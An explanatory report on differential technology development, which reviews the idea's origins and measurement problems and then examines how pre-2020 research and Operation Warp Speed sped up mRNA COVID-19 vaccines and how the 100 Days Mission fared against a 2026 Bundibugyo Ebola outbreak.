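# Differential development in biosecurity, cryptography, software security and nuclear fuel, and its lessons for AI

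## What is differential development, and how can its success be judged?

Differential development is a strategy for reducing the risks of technology by changing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before the dangerous ones they guard against. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002) for a policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

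People practised differential development before it had a name. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg traces what may be the earliest attempt to China's Warring States period, when followers of the philosopher Mo Zi developed methods of defensive warfare and taught them to cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.

Bostrom argued for the strategy partly because bans are weak. He thought it probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, and very hard to fully enforce a ban on one that needs neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single violation could be fatal if the technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild. Governments and funders can still influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which comes first. The researcher Michael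 Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks this gives up on bans too quickly. He points out that most people are right to have a lock even though it won't stop a determined burglar. The two positions are closer than they look, because Bostrom's definition already includes slowing technologies down, which an imperfect ban can do if it delays one by five years.

### Four kinds of technology

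The most systematic treatment is *Differential technology development* (2022), by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, a group based mainly at Oxford. They took climate policy as their model because the push for low-emission energy was an attempt to get one set of technologies into use ahead of another. *Science and Public Policy* published the peer-reviewed version in 2024 as *Risk-sensitive innovation*, and the strategy was renamed to match.

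Sandbrink and colleagues sort technologies into four categories. In their summary, a risk-increasing technology causes insidious harm or could cause a catastrophe. A gas heater is a small-scale example because it can give off carbon monoxide. A safety technology modifies the risky technology so that it does less harm, like a valve that cuts off the gas when the flame goes out. A defensive technology lowers the risk without changing the risky technology, like a carbon monoxide alarm. A substitute technology gives similar benefits at lower risk, like an electric heater.

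Sandberg gives larger-scale examples of safety technologies, including carbon capture at power plants and permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. His substitutes include replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals and low-enriched uranium for research reactors that once ran on weapons-grade fuel.

The line between defensive and safety technologies is not always clear. Sandberg classes seat belts and airbags as defensive technologies because they leave the basic car unchanged, but they could equally be called safety technologies because the manufacturer builds them into the car. The label matters much less here than whether a technology protects anyone, and many technologies are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both protection and harm.

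Nielsen gives examples of technologies that are hard to classify as defensive or offensive. A shield against long-range missiles looks defensive, but many analysts of Ronald Reagan's proposed system argued that a country safe from retaliation would be more willing to strike first. Vaccines protect people, but a state preparing a biological attack could vaccinate its own side beforehand. Nielsen still thinks vaccines are clearly protective on balance. Some well-informed people tell him that a given technology is "obviously" defensive, while equally well-informed people tell him the opposite. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies worth promoting is also contestable, since it included surveillance and, despite its dangers, early superintelligence. The easy cases, such as flame-retardant building materials, mostly involve technologies that people already understand. Funders most need the categories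 for technologies that do not exist yet, which are the hardest to classify reliably.

### Foresight and control over timing

Sandbrink and colleagues set two conditions for the strategy to be useful in practice. Someone must be able to foresee a technology's effects, or at least identify them once they appear, and someone must be able to change its timing. They conclude that both are sometimes possible. They describe the approach as one way to generate options for closer assessment, not a replacement for wider governance. In the first version of the preprint, they also wrote that the strategy can still help late in a harmful technology's spread, which reduces the need for foresight.

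Attempts to foresee a technology's effects have a mixed record. When someone asked Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, whether his weapon would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet military censors saw no reason to hold back Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, and American engineers later used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg, who tells both stories, thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists, for example, could anticipate the destructiveness of nuclear weapons from the difference in energy between chemical and nuclear reactions. It also helps if the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly, because people can then observe early harms before the large ones arrive.

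Training may make such forecasts a little more accurate. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, suggests that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, should forecast whether a technology will favor attackers or defenders and use the forecasts to influence the order of development. It cites a finding by the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research program, that one hour of training improved accuracy by about 14 percent over a year. But those forecasts were mostly about near-term world events, and the effects of an unbuilt technology are harder to predict.

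Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each brought their goal forward by a decade or more. He also warns against using them as models, since each consumed a noticeable share of a superpower's budget in an arms race. Solar power is a better guide. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 percent with every doubling of the total volume shipped, so ten doublings cut it to roughly a tenth of its starting level. When prices fall this way, early buyers who overpay help make the technology cheap for everyone later.

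Slowing a technology down is harder. Sandberg surveyed past bans and concludes that they can work when the technology needs large, costly and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when small groups can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight. A protective technology also needs only one willing funder, whereas preventing a dangerous one requires everyone capable of building it to hold back. The more such actors there are, the more likely it is that one of them will misjudge the risk.

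Funders have two main ways to pay for faster development. Push funding pays for research before there is a result, as a grant to a laboratory does. A pull incentive promises money for a finished product, such as a commitment to buy a drug if someone develops it. Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a one-in-five chance of success. With push funding, the sponsor spends $100 million and gets nothing for it four times in five. With a pull incentive, the sponsor pays only for success, but a company will want a reward of at least $500 million, because a one-in-five chance of anything less would not cover its costs. At $500 million, the sponsor spends the same amount on average under either arrangement. Push funding leaves the risk with the sponsor, who has to pick a promising project. A pull incentive moves the risk to the company, but the sponsor has to describe the product in advance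 and convince companies that it will pay.

### The exposure window

The urgency of a defense depends partly on the offense-defense balance, the ratio of what a defender must spend to prevent a given harm to what an attacker must spend to cause it. If a defender must spend $10 million to prevent what an attacker can do for $1 million, the balance favors offense ten to one. Research can move this ratio either way. Bostrom regarded advances that help both sides equally as neutral for security, except when countries one considers responsible made them.

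There are general arguments for expecting the balance to favor either side. Matt Clancy, in *When Technology Goes Bad*, observes that people working on beneficial technologies can seek collaborators openly, whereas those working on harmful ones must hide or be stopped, and that the tools for catching them improve as technology advances. Klug and colleagues, who model defense spending under uncertainty, stress that defenders must commit scarce resources before they know which threats will mature, while attackers can wait for a breakthrough and exploit it. These arguments can both be true, but Clancy's is much weaker when the dangerous knowledge comes from open, well-meant research, because attackers then don't need to discover it in secret. It also applies poorly to governments, which can run large projects in secret.

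The exposure window is the time between the arrival of a dangerous capability and the wide use of a defense against it. Bostrom called it the "period of vulnerability". If the capability arrives in year 10 and the defense is in wide use by year 14, the window is four years. A program that brings the defense forward to year 11 would cut the window to one year, as would a restriction that delays the capability until year 13. Delaying the capability by two years and bringing the defense forward by two would close the window. Research that speeds up both by two years would still leave a four-year window, from year 8 to year 12.

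Shortening the window can be worthwhile even if the defense still arrives late. If the chance of a disaster is 5 percent in each unprotected year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18.5 percent over four years (1 − 0.95⁴) and just under 10 percent over two. These figures are invented, and real dangers seldom stay constant from year to year. The window has to be measured until the defense is widely used, because an effective vaccine that exists in one laboratory in year 11 but reaches the public in year 14 leaves almost everyone exposed for the full four years.

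### Five tests for past attempts

The following tests are a yardstick made for comparing the cases in the later sections, and not an established standard.

1. Was the effort deliberate? Some defenses appear as by-products of commerce or curiosity. They may be very useful, but they are weak evidence that anyone can steer the order of technologies on purpose.
2. Did it bring the defense forward? The relevant comparison is with the date at which the defense would have arrived anyway.
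3. Did the defense come into wide use? Permissive action links are a warning here. According to Sandberg, military resentment held up their adoption for years after they became mandatory, and officers may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros.
4. Did the effort help attackers? Research on protection can produce dangerous knowledge, or train more people in dangerous techniques.
5. Did it last? Budgets and rules often date from a moment of alarm, and the danger may outlive the alarm.

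An effort could do well on all five and still reduce harm less than its backers hoped, because people may respond to protection by taking more risk. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find this in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models rival states deciding when to deploy risky technologies. When the rivals are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer also makes deploying them more attractive, so the work may reduce risk less than intended or even increase it. The model shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

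It is hardest to establish whether an effort brought the defense forward, because no one can observe what would have happened without it. The defense that arrived in year 14 might otherwise have come in year 16, in which case the effort gained two years, or it might have come in year 14 anyway, in which case the effort gained nothing. The historical record would be the same in both cases. No general assumption is safe either. Sandberg notes that independent inventors sometimes reach the same technology at about the same time, because the preconditions are in place and many people want it, and then one more program may change the date very little. Other inventions lie known but unused for long periods until someone invests in them, and a small program might bring these forward by decades. Even Sandberg's figure of a decade or more for the Manhattan Project is an estimate that depends on what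 would have happened without the project.

Researchers can narrow the uncertainty by looking for a necessary step that no one else was funding, comparing the technology with similar ones that had no such support, or checking what informed people predicted before the effort began. None of these methods is decisive. Money for protection also tends to arrive with a crisis, when many others are also rushing to solve the same problem. For example, anyone who credits early research on vaccine platforms, the reusable designs behind some COVID-19 vaccines, has to separate its effect from that of the enormous sums spent after the outbreak.

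The choice of cases can mislead as well. Bostrom described a "good-story bias" that leads people to overrate future scenarios that would make good films, because they have met those most often. A similar bias probably affects how people think about the past. Sandberg finds two popular examples of successful bans, the Chinese restrictions on sea trade and the Ottoman ban on printing, highly debatable. The Chinese policies changed in purpose and severity over the centuries, and there is little evidence for a comprehensive Ottoman ban.

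Studying only well-known cases can also distort the estimated success rate. Suppose there are twenty efforts to speed up the development of a defense, and four succeed. If all four successes become well known but only two of the sixteen failures do, a historian who studies those six cases will find a success rate of 67 percent, when the true rate is 20 percent. The bias can also run the other way, because people may overlook a defense that prevented a disaster. Vaccine platforms, encryption and reactor fuel are all unusually well documented, so the share of successes among them is a poor estimate of how often such efforts succeed.

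## Did research funded before COVID-19 make the vaccines arrive sooner?

Research funded before COVID-19 almost certainly made the vaccines arrive sooner. The best-documented part of that research led to the mRNA vaccines, which use messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the cell's protein-building machinery. It is harder to say how much time the research saved, because other kinds of vaccine followed only weeks or months later, and the US government also saved time by paying for trials and manufacturing to run in parallel.

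### How an mRNA vaccine works

Many older vaccines contain a weakened or killed virus, or a piece of one, while an mRNA vaccine contains instructions for making a piece of the virus. For COVID-19, that piece is the spike, the protein that the coronavirus uses to enter cells. Scientists copy the gene for the spike as a strand of mRNA, wrap it in tiny particles of fat and inject it into a muscle. Cells absorb the particles, make the spike and briefly carry it on their surface, where the immune system learns to recognize it. *An Appraisal of the Current Scenario in Vaccine Research for COVID-19* explains that the mRNA cannot copy itself and does not enter the cell nucleus, where the DNA is.

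By January 2020 researchers had solved three problems that had held back mRNA vaccines. One was that the body treats foreign RNA as a sign of infection and responds with inflammation. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) traces the solution to Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania. In 2005, after more than a decade of work, they made mRNA that largely escaped this response. In 2008 they showed that pseudouridine, a close relative of one of RNA's four building blocks, also made the mRNA more stable.

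Bare mRNA also breaks down quickly and has trouble getting into cells. Particles of fat called lipid nanoparticles protect it and help cells absorb it. *The 2020 Pandemic* lists four ingredients in Moderna's version: an ionizable lipid, a phospholipid, cholesterol and a lipid attached to polyethylene glycol. Pieter Cullis and colleagues at the University of British Columbia pioneered the technology, largely with Canadian public money.

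The remaining problem was the shape of the spike, which changes when the virus fuses with a cell. Antibodies work better if they target the shape it has before fusion. Researchers learned this from respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of lung infections, while investigating why a vaccine against it had failed in 1966. They then applied this to MERS, a deadly coronavirus first identified in 2012. *Immunogenicity and structures of a rationally designed prefusion MERS-CoV spike antigen* (Pallesen, Wang and colleagues, 2017) described how to hold the MERS spike in its earlier shape by replacing two of its amino acids with proline, which is unusually rigid. This greatly increased the yield of protein and produced potent antibodies. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine uses the same two substitutions.

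The MERS work gave vaccine designers a tested version of the spike, so they didn't have to compare different versions while the virus spread. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* notes that the spike would likely have been a clear choice of target even without that work, because it resembles the entry proteins of other viruses.

### From genome to authorization

Together, these inventions make a vaccine platform. To design a vaccine against a new virus, a company changes the sequence of the mRNA and leaves most of the rest alone. It doesn't need a sample of the virus. But the new vaccine is still a new medicine, so someone has to find the right dose, test whether it is safe and prevents disease, and make enough of it.

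The timeline of Moderna's vaccine, which the company developed with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), shows which stages of development took the most time. *Potential of Immune-Related Therapy in COVID-19* gives the start dates of the vaccine's first two trials, and a review titled *SARS-CoV-2* gives the start date of the third.

| Event | Date (2020) | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
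| Scientists publish the genome | 10 January | 0 |
| NIH and Moderna settle the vaccine's sequence | 13 January | 3 |
| First volunteer receives an injection (phase 1) | 16 March | 66 |
| Phase 2 trial begins | 29 May | 140 |
| Phase 3 trial begins | 27 July | 199 |
| Moderna announces its first efficacy result | 16 November | 311 |
| US regulator authorizes emergency use | 18 December | 343 |

Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech were slightly faster. They announced their first efficacy result on 9 November. Britain began using their vaccine on 8 December, which is usually counted as the first use of a COVID-19 vaccine outside a trial. The United States authorized it on 11 December.

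Design took three days, making and checking the first doses took another 63, and trials and review took the remaining 277, about four-fifths of the total. Faster design could therefore shorten the wait by at most three more days, so governments that now want a vaccine within 100 days have to save time mainly in the later steps.

### Operation Warp Speed

Normally, a company finishes one trial before paying for the next, and builds up production only when it expects to have a product to sell. Operation Warp Speed, a US program launched in May 2020, paid companies to overlap their trials and build up production while the trials were still running. If a vaccine had failed, the public would have lost much of the money spent on it.

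Moderna's trials overlapped, with phase 3 starting well before a full set of phase 2 results could have been ready. Volunteers received their two doses 28 days apart, so the first people in phase 2 could not have had their second dose before 26 June, and phase 3 began a month later. It enrolled 30,420 people and found the vaccine 94.1 percent effective, according to *Analysing the Launch of COVID-19 Vaccine National Rollouts*.

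Early manufacturing probably saved more time. If large-scale production had started only after authorization, almost nobody could have had a dose by mid-January 2021. By then the United States had received 31 million doses but administered only 12 million, because in those first weeks, at least, it was short of people and places to give injections.

It is less clear that public money brought the efficacy results forward. Pfizer had no US funding for its trials, yet it reported a week before Moderna. It still had public support, through a large US purchase order and the $445 million that Germany gave its partner BioNTech. The timing also depended partly on the epidemic, because a trial of this kind produces its result once enough volunteers have fallen ill, and infections in the United States rose steeply that autumn.

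The National Academy of Medicine's *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccines Under Operation Warp Speed* calls the program a model for reducing the risk of medical innovation. It does not estimate how many days the program saved, and nobody can find the number by subtraction, because testing and manufacturing in parallel depended on having a candidate ready in March. Without the parallel work, the same candidate would probably have reached the public many months later.

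### Who paid for the early research, and why

Lalani and colleagues tried to measure how much US public money had gone into the mRNA vaccines. They used 121 patents and the published history of the field to list 205 researchers behind the key inventions. They then searched for those researchers' papers and found 2,676 NIH grants connected with them. A grant scored one point if someone on the list led it and another if its title or abstract mentioned a key invention or COVID-19. They read the abstracts of the grants with two points and judged 34 to be directly related to the vaccines. They also counted spending by the Defense Department and by BARDA, the US agency that pays for developing medicines against health emergencies.

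By one count, the US government spent $337 million on directly related research from 1985 to 2019, in 2022 dollars. BARDA supplied $148 million, NIH $116 million and the Defense Department $72 million. By March 2022 total spending had reached $31.9 billion, including $29.2 billion to buy vaccines. The early research therefore made up about 1 percent of the total.

The $337 million is a minimum, and it depends heavily on what counts as related. Lalani and colleagues left out a further $5.9 billion in grants that they judged indirectly related, as well as all spending by companies, charities and other countries. Another study, which searched more broadly, put NIH spending on mRNA vaccines before 2020 at $943 million. The $337 million also understates the price of a faster vaccine because Lalani and colleagues worked backward from two vaccines that succeeded. A funder in 2010 would have had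 to pay for the failures as well, because it couldn't have known which approach would work.

A large part of the counted money was meant for outbreaks. BARDA's whole contribution was a 2016 award to Moderna for a Zika vaccine. In 2011, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, began investing in vaccines made from genetic material to protect soldiers from infectious disease, and its money supported Moderna and the German company CureVac. The two agencies provided 65 percent of the total. The NIH spending is harder to classify, because about 85 percent of it came from the NIH's infectious disease institute, which also works on familiar infections such as HIV. At least some of the NIH's work on MERS was explicitly preparation for a pandemic. Columbia University's lecture notice *Kizzmekia Corbett* (2020) describes how Corbett's group at the NIH used MERS to test a "plug and play" method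 for making vaccines against related viruses.

Cancer research looks more important if one includes the private and foreign money that the study left out. CureVac's founders started the company in 2000 to develop cancer therapies, according to *How Did We Get Here*. BioNTech's founders, Özlem Türeci and Uğur Şahin, were also cancer researchers, and had German public funding from the late 1990s. The NIH's cancer institute supplied only $4 million of the $337 million, but that share is a poor measure of how much the hope of treating cancer contributed to the field as a whole.

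Karikó and Weissman published their breakthrough on modified mRNA six years before DARPA's program began. Money aimed at outbreaks mostly came after that discovery, and paid to turn it into vaccines that people could test. Several agencies recognized a promising technology and deliberately paid for steps that companies might otherwise have left until later, though nobody planned the whole sequence from modified mRNA to a pandemic vaccine.

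### How much sooner did the vaccines arrive?

Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026) note in *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* that vaccine development typically takes a decade or more. Early research does not explain all of the time saved on COVID-19 vaccines. Companies normally stop to raise money, wait for results and may have to search for enough infected people to complete a trial. All of that changed in 2020, whatever kind of vaccine a company was making.

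A better comparison is with the other vaccines of the time. Britain authorized the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine on 30 December 2020, about three weeks after it began using Pfizer's. The United States authorized the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on 27 February 2021, eleven weeks after Pfizer's. Both use a harmless virus to carry the gene for the spike protein. Without mRNA vaccines, Britain might have waited a few weeks longer for its first doses, and the United States a few months. But about 92 percent of fully vaccinated Americans received an mRNA vaccine, and other manufacturers probably could not have replaced so many doses quickly.

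The comparison also understates what early research as a whole achieved, because the competing vaccines depended on it too. Oxford's researchers had already tried their carrier virus in a vaccine against MERS. The mRNA work alone may have saved weeks or months, and all the research on vaccine platforms and coronaviruses together probably saved more. We can only guess how much more, because no country responded to COVID-19 without access to that research.

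Early funding did not guarantee a fast or effective vaccine. CureVac had DARPA's support and in 2013 began the first human trial of an mRNA vaccine, against rabies. Its first COVID-19 vaccine was only 48 percent effective in a large trial, and the company withdrew it from European review in October 2021. Many scientists suspected that the vaccine was weak because it used unmodified mRNA, although the low dose and new variants of the virus may have contributed. If those scientists are right, the work on modified mRNA mattered more than CureVac's early start.

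*Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* (Okuyama, 2022) compares BioNTech and Moderna with a Japanese company that failed to develop an mRNA vaccine quickly. It attributes the difference partly to the years BioNTech and Moderna had spent studying the technology and running trials for other diseases, along with help from their governments. This suggests that practice with other vaccines was an important part of their head start, although a comparison of three companies can't separate its effect from those of money, management and luck.

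### Lives saved

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) made the most cited estimate of the vaccines' benefit in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*. They fitted an epidemic model to recorded deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, and then ran it again without vaccines. The run without vaccines had 14.4 million more deaths in the year from 8 December 2020 (95 percent credible interval 13.7 to 15.9 million). When they fitted the model to excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, to allow for cases that countries had missed, the estimate rose to 19.8 million.

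The intervals look much too narrow because they leave out uncertainty about how people would have behaved without vaccines. The model assumes that precautions would have been the same, but governments and individuals would probably have done more to avoid infection as deaths mounted, so the vaccines may have saved fewer lives than estimated.

*Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination during 2020-2024* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler method. For each age group, it multiplied the number of people by the share who would have caught the virus without a vaccine, the share of those infected who would have died, and the share of deaths that vaccination prevents. Suppose 20 percent of a million people would have caught the virus and 2 percent of those infected would have died. A vaccine that prevents 75 percent of those 4,000 deaths saves 3,000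 lives.

Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that the vaccines saved 2.5 million lives up to October 2024. The estimate ranged from 1.4 to 4.0 million when they changed one assumption at a time, and from 1.0 to 6.0 million when they changed two. About 1.1 million of the 2.5 million lives were saved before the Omicron variant, a period that roughly matches the year Watson and colleagues studied. Even the lower of Watson's two figures is about thirteen times as large. Ioannidis and colleagues assumed lower death rates among the infected, and that only 20 percent of those vaccinated before any infection would have caught the virus by November 2021. The vaccines probably saved millions of lives, but the total remains uncertain by millions.

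Even the low estimate of 1.1 million deaths seems enough to justify the spending. Benjamin and colleagues put the cost of developing and delivering the vaccines at $79.4 billion, excluding research before 2020. Their lower valuation of the benefits, $4.8 trillion, relies on the estimate of 19.8 million deaths. If the benefits were scaled down in proportion to 1.1 million deaths, they would be about $265 billion, more than three times the cost.

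These figures cover every type of vaccine and compare vaccination with no vaccination at all, so they don't measure what the early research contributed. The benefit of that research is the number of deaths avoided in the weeks or months by which it sped up vaccination. That number is smaller and depends on how bad the epidemic was at the time.

The benefit also depended on where people lived. By 8 December 2021, about 56 percent of the world's population had received at least one dose. In the countries Watson and colleagues studied, 69 percent of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with under 4 percent in low-income ones. Most people in poor countries were still unprotected by vaccination a year after the first injection in Britain. Watson and colleagues estimate that vaccinating 20 percent of people in every low-income country would have prevented 45 percent more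 deaths there than vaccination actually did.

### Help to attackers, and whether the effort lasted

The mRNA work probably gave attackers little help. Its main products are a way to get instructions into cells and a stabilized copy of a single viral protein, which cannot spread from person to person. Manufacturers can also work from a genetic sequence, so they have less need to grow dangerous viruses in bulk. Nielsen's concern that an attacker could vaccinate its own side before attacking applies to any faster way of making vaccines.

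Since the emergency, mRNA technology has fared better than political support for it. By 2023 companies were testing hundreds of products that combine mRNA with lipid nanoparticles, including influenza vaccines and cancer treatments. These markets may keep factories and expertise in place between pandemics. But in 2025 the US health department began winding down BARDA's mRNA vaccine projects, and *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research* (Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues, 2026) warns that growing scrutiny of NIH grants could threaten decades of progress. Companies have good reason to continue with influenza and cancer, where they expect patients every year, but much less reason to prepare for a virus that has not yet caused an outbreak, as the NIH group's work on MERS did.

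## Can a vaccine be ready within 100 days of a new outbreak?

No one has yet developed a new vaccine within 100 days of an outbreak. An expert group set that target for the G7 countries in 2021. The target's most demanding test so far began in May 2026, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared an outbreak of Ebola caused by Bundibugyo virus, for which there was no vaccine. By day 100, two candidate vaccines were in their first human trials, but neither had entered a trial that could show whether it prevents disease.

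### When the clock starts and stops

The 100-day target comes from the Pandemic Preparedness Partnership's *100 Days Mission to respond to future pandemic threats* (2021). It builds on an earlier goal of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pools money from governments and charities to develop vaccines against epidemic diseases. CEPI wanted an effective vaccine within 100 days of scientists sequencing a pathogen, but the partnership counts the 100 days from when the World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international public health emergency.

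The WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency 20 days after the virus's genome was released. Britain authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December 2020, which was 307 days after the declaration, where the partnership starts counting, and 327 days after the genome's release, where CEPI starts. Counting from the declaration can therefore make a response look faster than it was if the declaration is slow.

The partnership's goal for day 100 was to have accurate rapid tests, a first set of treatments, and a safe, effective vaccine that factories were ready to produce at scale. Most people would still be unvaccinated at that point, so meeting the target would not by itself end the period of exposure. The partnership accepted that some pathogens would need many years of work before this was possible, but thought the world should aim to be ready within five years. That deadline fell in June 2026, a month after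 the DRC declared its outbreak.

One of the partnership's three proposals for saving time was to prepare prototype vaccines. Viruses from at least 25 families can cause disease in people, and nobody can make a vaccine against every virus in those families. Researchers can instead take a vaccine against one representative virus from a family through early human trials, then adapt it when a related virus causes an outbreak, much as they used work on MERS to develop COVID-19 vaccines. The partnership gave priority to respiratory viruses and put Ebola in a second group with Lassa, Nipah, Rift Valley fever and chikungunya.

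It also proposed a standing network of trial sites, which would study ordinary diseases between emergencies and switch to a new pathogen when one appeared. Finally, it wanted governments and companies to keep vaccine factories ready. Idle factories soon become outdated, so the partnership suggested using them to make routine vaccines for adults.

These measures would not remove the hardest obstacle, which is the time needed to test whether a vaccine works. Moderna's large COVID-19 trial took 112 days to produce its first efficacy result, even during a severe epidemic. Regulators could meet the target only by authorizing a vaccine on other evidence, most likely an immune marker, which is a measurement such as an antibody level that predicts whether someone is protected. CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* lists faster identification of these markers as one way to save time. Researchers usually need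 efficacy trials of similar vaccines to find a reliable marker, so they are least likely to have one for an unfamiliar virus. Relying on a marker also risks authorizing a vaccine that works poorly. CureVac's first COVID-19 vaccine seemed promising enough for a large trial, and only that trial showed how poorly it worked.

### The estimate of eight million lives

The best-known estimate of what the mission could achieve comes from Barnsley and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*. They fitted an existing epidemic model to excess deaths in the pandemic, then reran it as if a vaccine had been available within 100 days. If countries had kept the restrictions they actually used, the earlier vaccine would have prevented 8.3 million more deaths (95 percent credible interval 7.7 to 8.7 million), mostly in lower-middle-income countries.

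Governments with a vaccine would probably have relaxed their restrictions sooner, so Barnsley and colleagues also modeled that case. Deaths prevented fell to 5.8 million, but countries together spent 12,600 fewer days under restrictions. In another scenario, which kept the historical restrictions but added more manufacturing and stronger health systems, deaths prevented rose to 11 million.

Even the lowest of these figures may be too high. The model belongs to the same line of work as Watson and colleagues' estimate for the first year of vaccination, which is many times higher than Ioannidis and colleagues' figure for the period before Omicron. The 8.3 million figure also applies only if the mission succeeds. A program that raised the chance of success by ten percentage points would be worth a tenth of that, or about 830,000 lives in a pandemic like COVID-19, which would still justify a very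 large budget.

### The Bundibugyo outbreak

Several related viruses cause Ebola disease. One, long known as Zaire ebolavirus, caused most earlier outbreaks, including the West African epidemic of 2014–2016, which killed more than 11,000 people. Scientists identified Bundibugyo virus only in 2007, and it had caused just two outbreaks before 2026. According to Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* (2026), researchers considered it rare and gave priority to the Zaire virus.

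Ervebo, the vaccine against Zaire ebolavirus, was also delayed for years. It uses a modified livestock virus to carry a Zaire surface protein. Canadian government scientists had shown by 2005 that it protected monkeys, but large human trials began only during the West African epidemic. The epidemic brought funding and enough cases for an efficacy trial in Guinea in 2015. Earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks were too small to bring either.

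Three vaccines mattered most in the response to the 2026 outbreak. Ervebo was already licensed against Zaire ebolavirus, and laboratory and animal tests suggested it might give some protection against Bundibugyo. The University of Oxford and the Serum Institute of India made a new vaccine using the same carrier virus as the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine. Moderna made an mRNA vaccine.

| Event | Date (2026) | Days since the DRC declared the outbreak |
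|---|---|---|
| The DRC declares the outbreak | 15 May | 0 |
| First volunteer receives Oxford's vaccine, in Britain | 24 July | 70 |
| Moderna announces the start of its first human trial | 4 August | 81 |
| The 100-day mark | 23 August | 100 |
| Efficacy trial opens in the DRC with Ervebo | 26 October | 164 |
| First participant in the efficacy trial receives Oxford's vaccine | 30 November | 199 |

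The WHO declared an international emergency within days of 15 May, so the partnership's starting point would give almost the same count. The date of the first Ervebo dose is slightly uncertain. Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026) gives it as 26 October, but the announcement is dated 23 October, which would be day 161.

The outbreak grew quickly in the meantime. The DRC had confirmed more than 2,500 cases and 1,000 deaths when Oxford vaccinated its first volunteer (Eastleigh Voice, *Scientists begin first human testing of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine*). By 7 September, day 115, there were 6,757 cases and 3,267 deaths (WHO, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). The latest WHO count for the DRC, up to 29 November, is 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths (reported in Infokava, *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000*,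 2026). The Congolese authorities' figures are slightly lower, at 12,254 and 6,025.

More than half of those deaths had happened by day 115, so even a vaccine that met the 100-day target would have come too late for roughly half of the people who have died so far. Health workers would still have had to get doses to the others in time to help them.

### Which steps took the time

Design and early manufacturing were fast. The vaccine went from concept to clinic in eight weeks, according to David Pulido-Gomez of Oxford's Pandemic Sciences Institute, and the Oxford Vaccine Group reports that the Serum Institute made about 620,000 doses within two weeks. Oxford gave its first human dose 70 days after the declaration, compared with 104 days after the genome's publication for COVID-19. These counts start from different events, but Oxford's work on earlier vaccines had clearly given it a method it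 could reuse quickly. Like the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, the new vaccine offers little that an attacker could use.

The next stage was much slower. Oxford's vaccine took another 129 days to get from its first volunteer to the efficacy trial. Researchers spent part of that time collecting early data on safety and immune responses, which the WHO's advisers reviewed before recommending the vaccine for the trial in early November.

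Early testing cannot explain the whole delay, because Ervebo had completed it years before and still did not enter the trial until day 164. Gavi's *The world's first Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine has entered human trials* (2026) reports that health workers were only beginning to prepare for a study of Ervebo in late July. CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026) shows that the trial still lacked ethical and regulatory approval on 13 October, day 151.

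A much faster response would have required both a Bundibugyo vaccine that had already finished early human trials and an efficacy trial that was ready to start. If researchers had finished the early trials before May, the vaccine might have entered the efficacy trial alongside Ervebo on day 164, which would have saved only 35 days. If only the efficacy trial had been ready, doctors could have tested Ervebo sooner, but Oxford's vaccine would still have had to wait for its early trial results.

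When Uganda declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, another cause of Ebola, on 30 January 2025, it already had doses of a candidate vaccine in the country and a trial plan left over from an outbreak in 2022. Researchers began vaccinating four days later. The outbreak ended within three months, with too few cases to show whether the vaccine worked. Uganda also had better conditions for a trial than the eastern DRC, where armed groups have attacked health workers and fighting has kept medical teams out of some communities. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the delay in the DRC came from approvals and how much from the conflict.

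The conflict also makes the trial harder to run now that it has begun. The Tumaini trial uses ring vaccination, in which researchers find the contacts of each confirmed patient and offer them a vaccine. This concentrates doses on the people most likely to fall ill, and it can produce a result with fewer volunteers than a trial in the general population. But it works only if health workers know who the contacts are. AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026) reports that new cases are still appearing among people nobody was monitoring. Of the 720 deaths the WHO recorded in the three weeks to 17 November, 452 happened outside treatment centers.

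At the start of December, the trial had no efficacy result for any vaccine. Moderna's doses had reached the DRC, and CEPI expected them to enter the trial shortly (*First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC*, 2026). Moderna and Ugandan researchers had announced a separate early trial on 27 November, with about 224 healthy volunteers, some as young as one year old. That trial can test safety and immune responses, but not whether the vaccine prevents Ebola.

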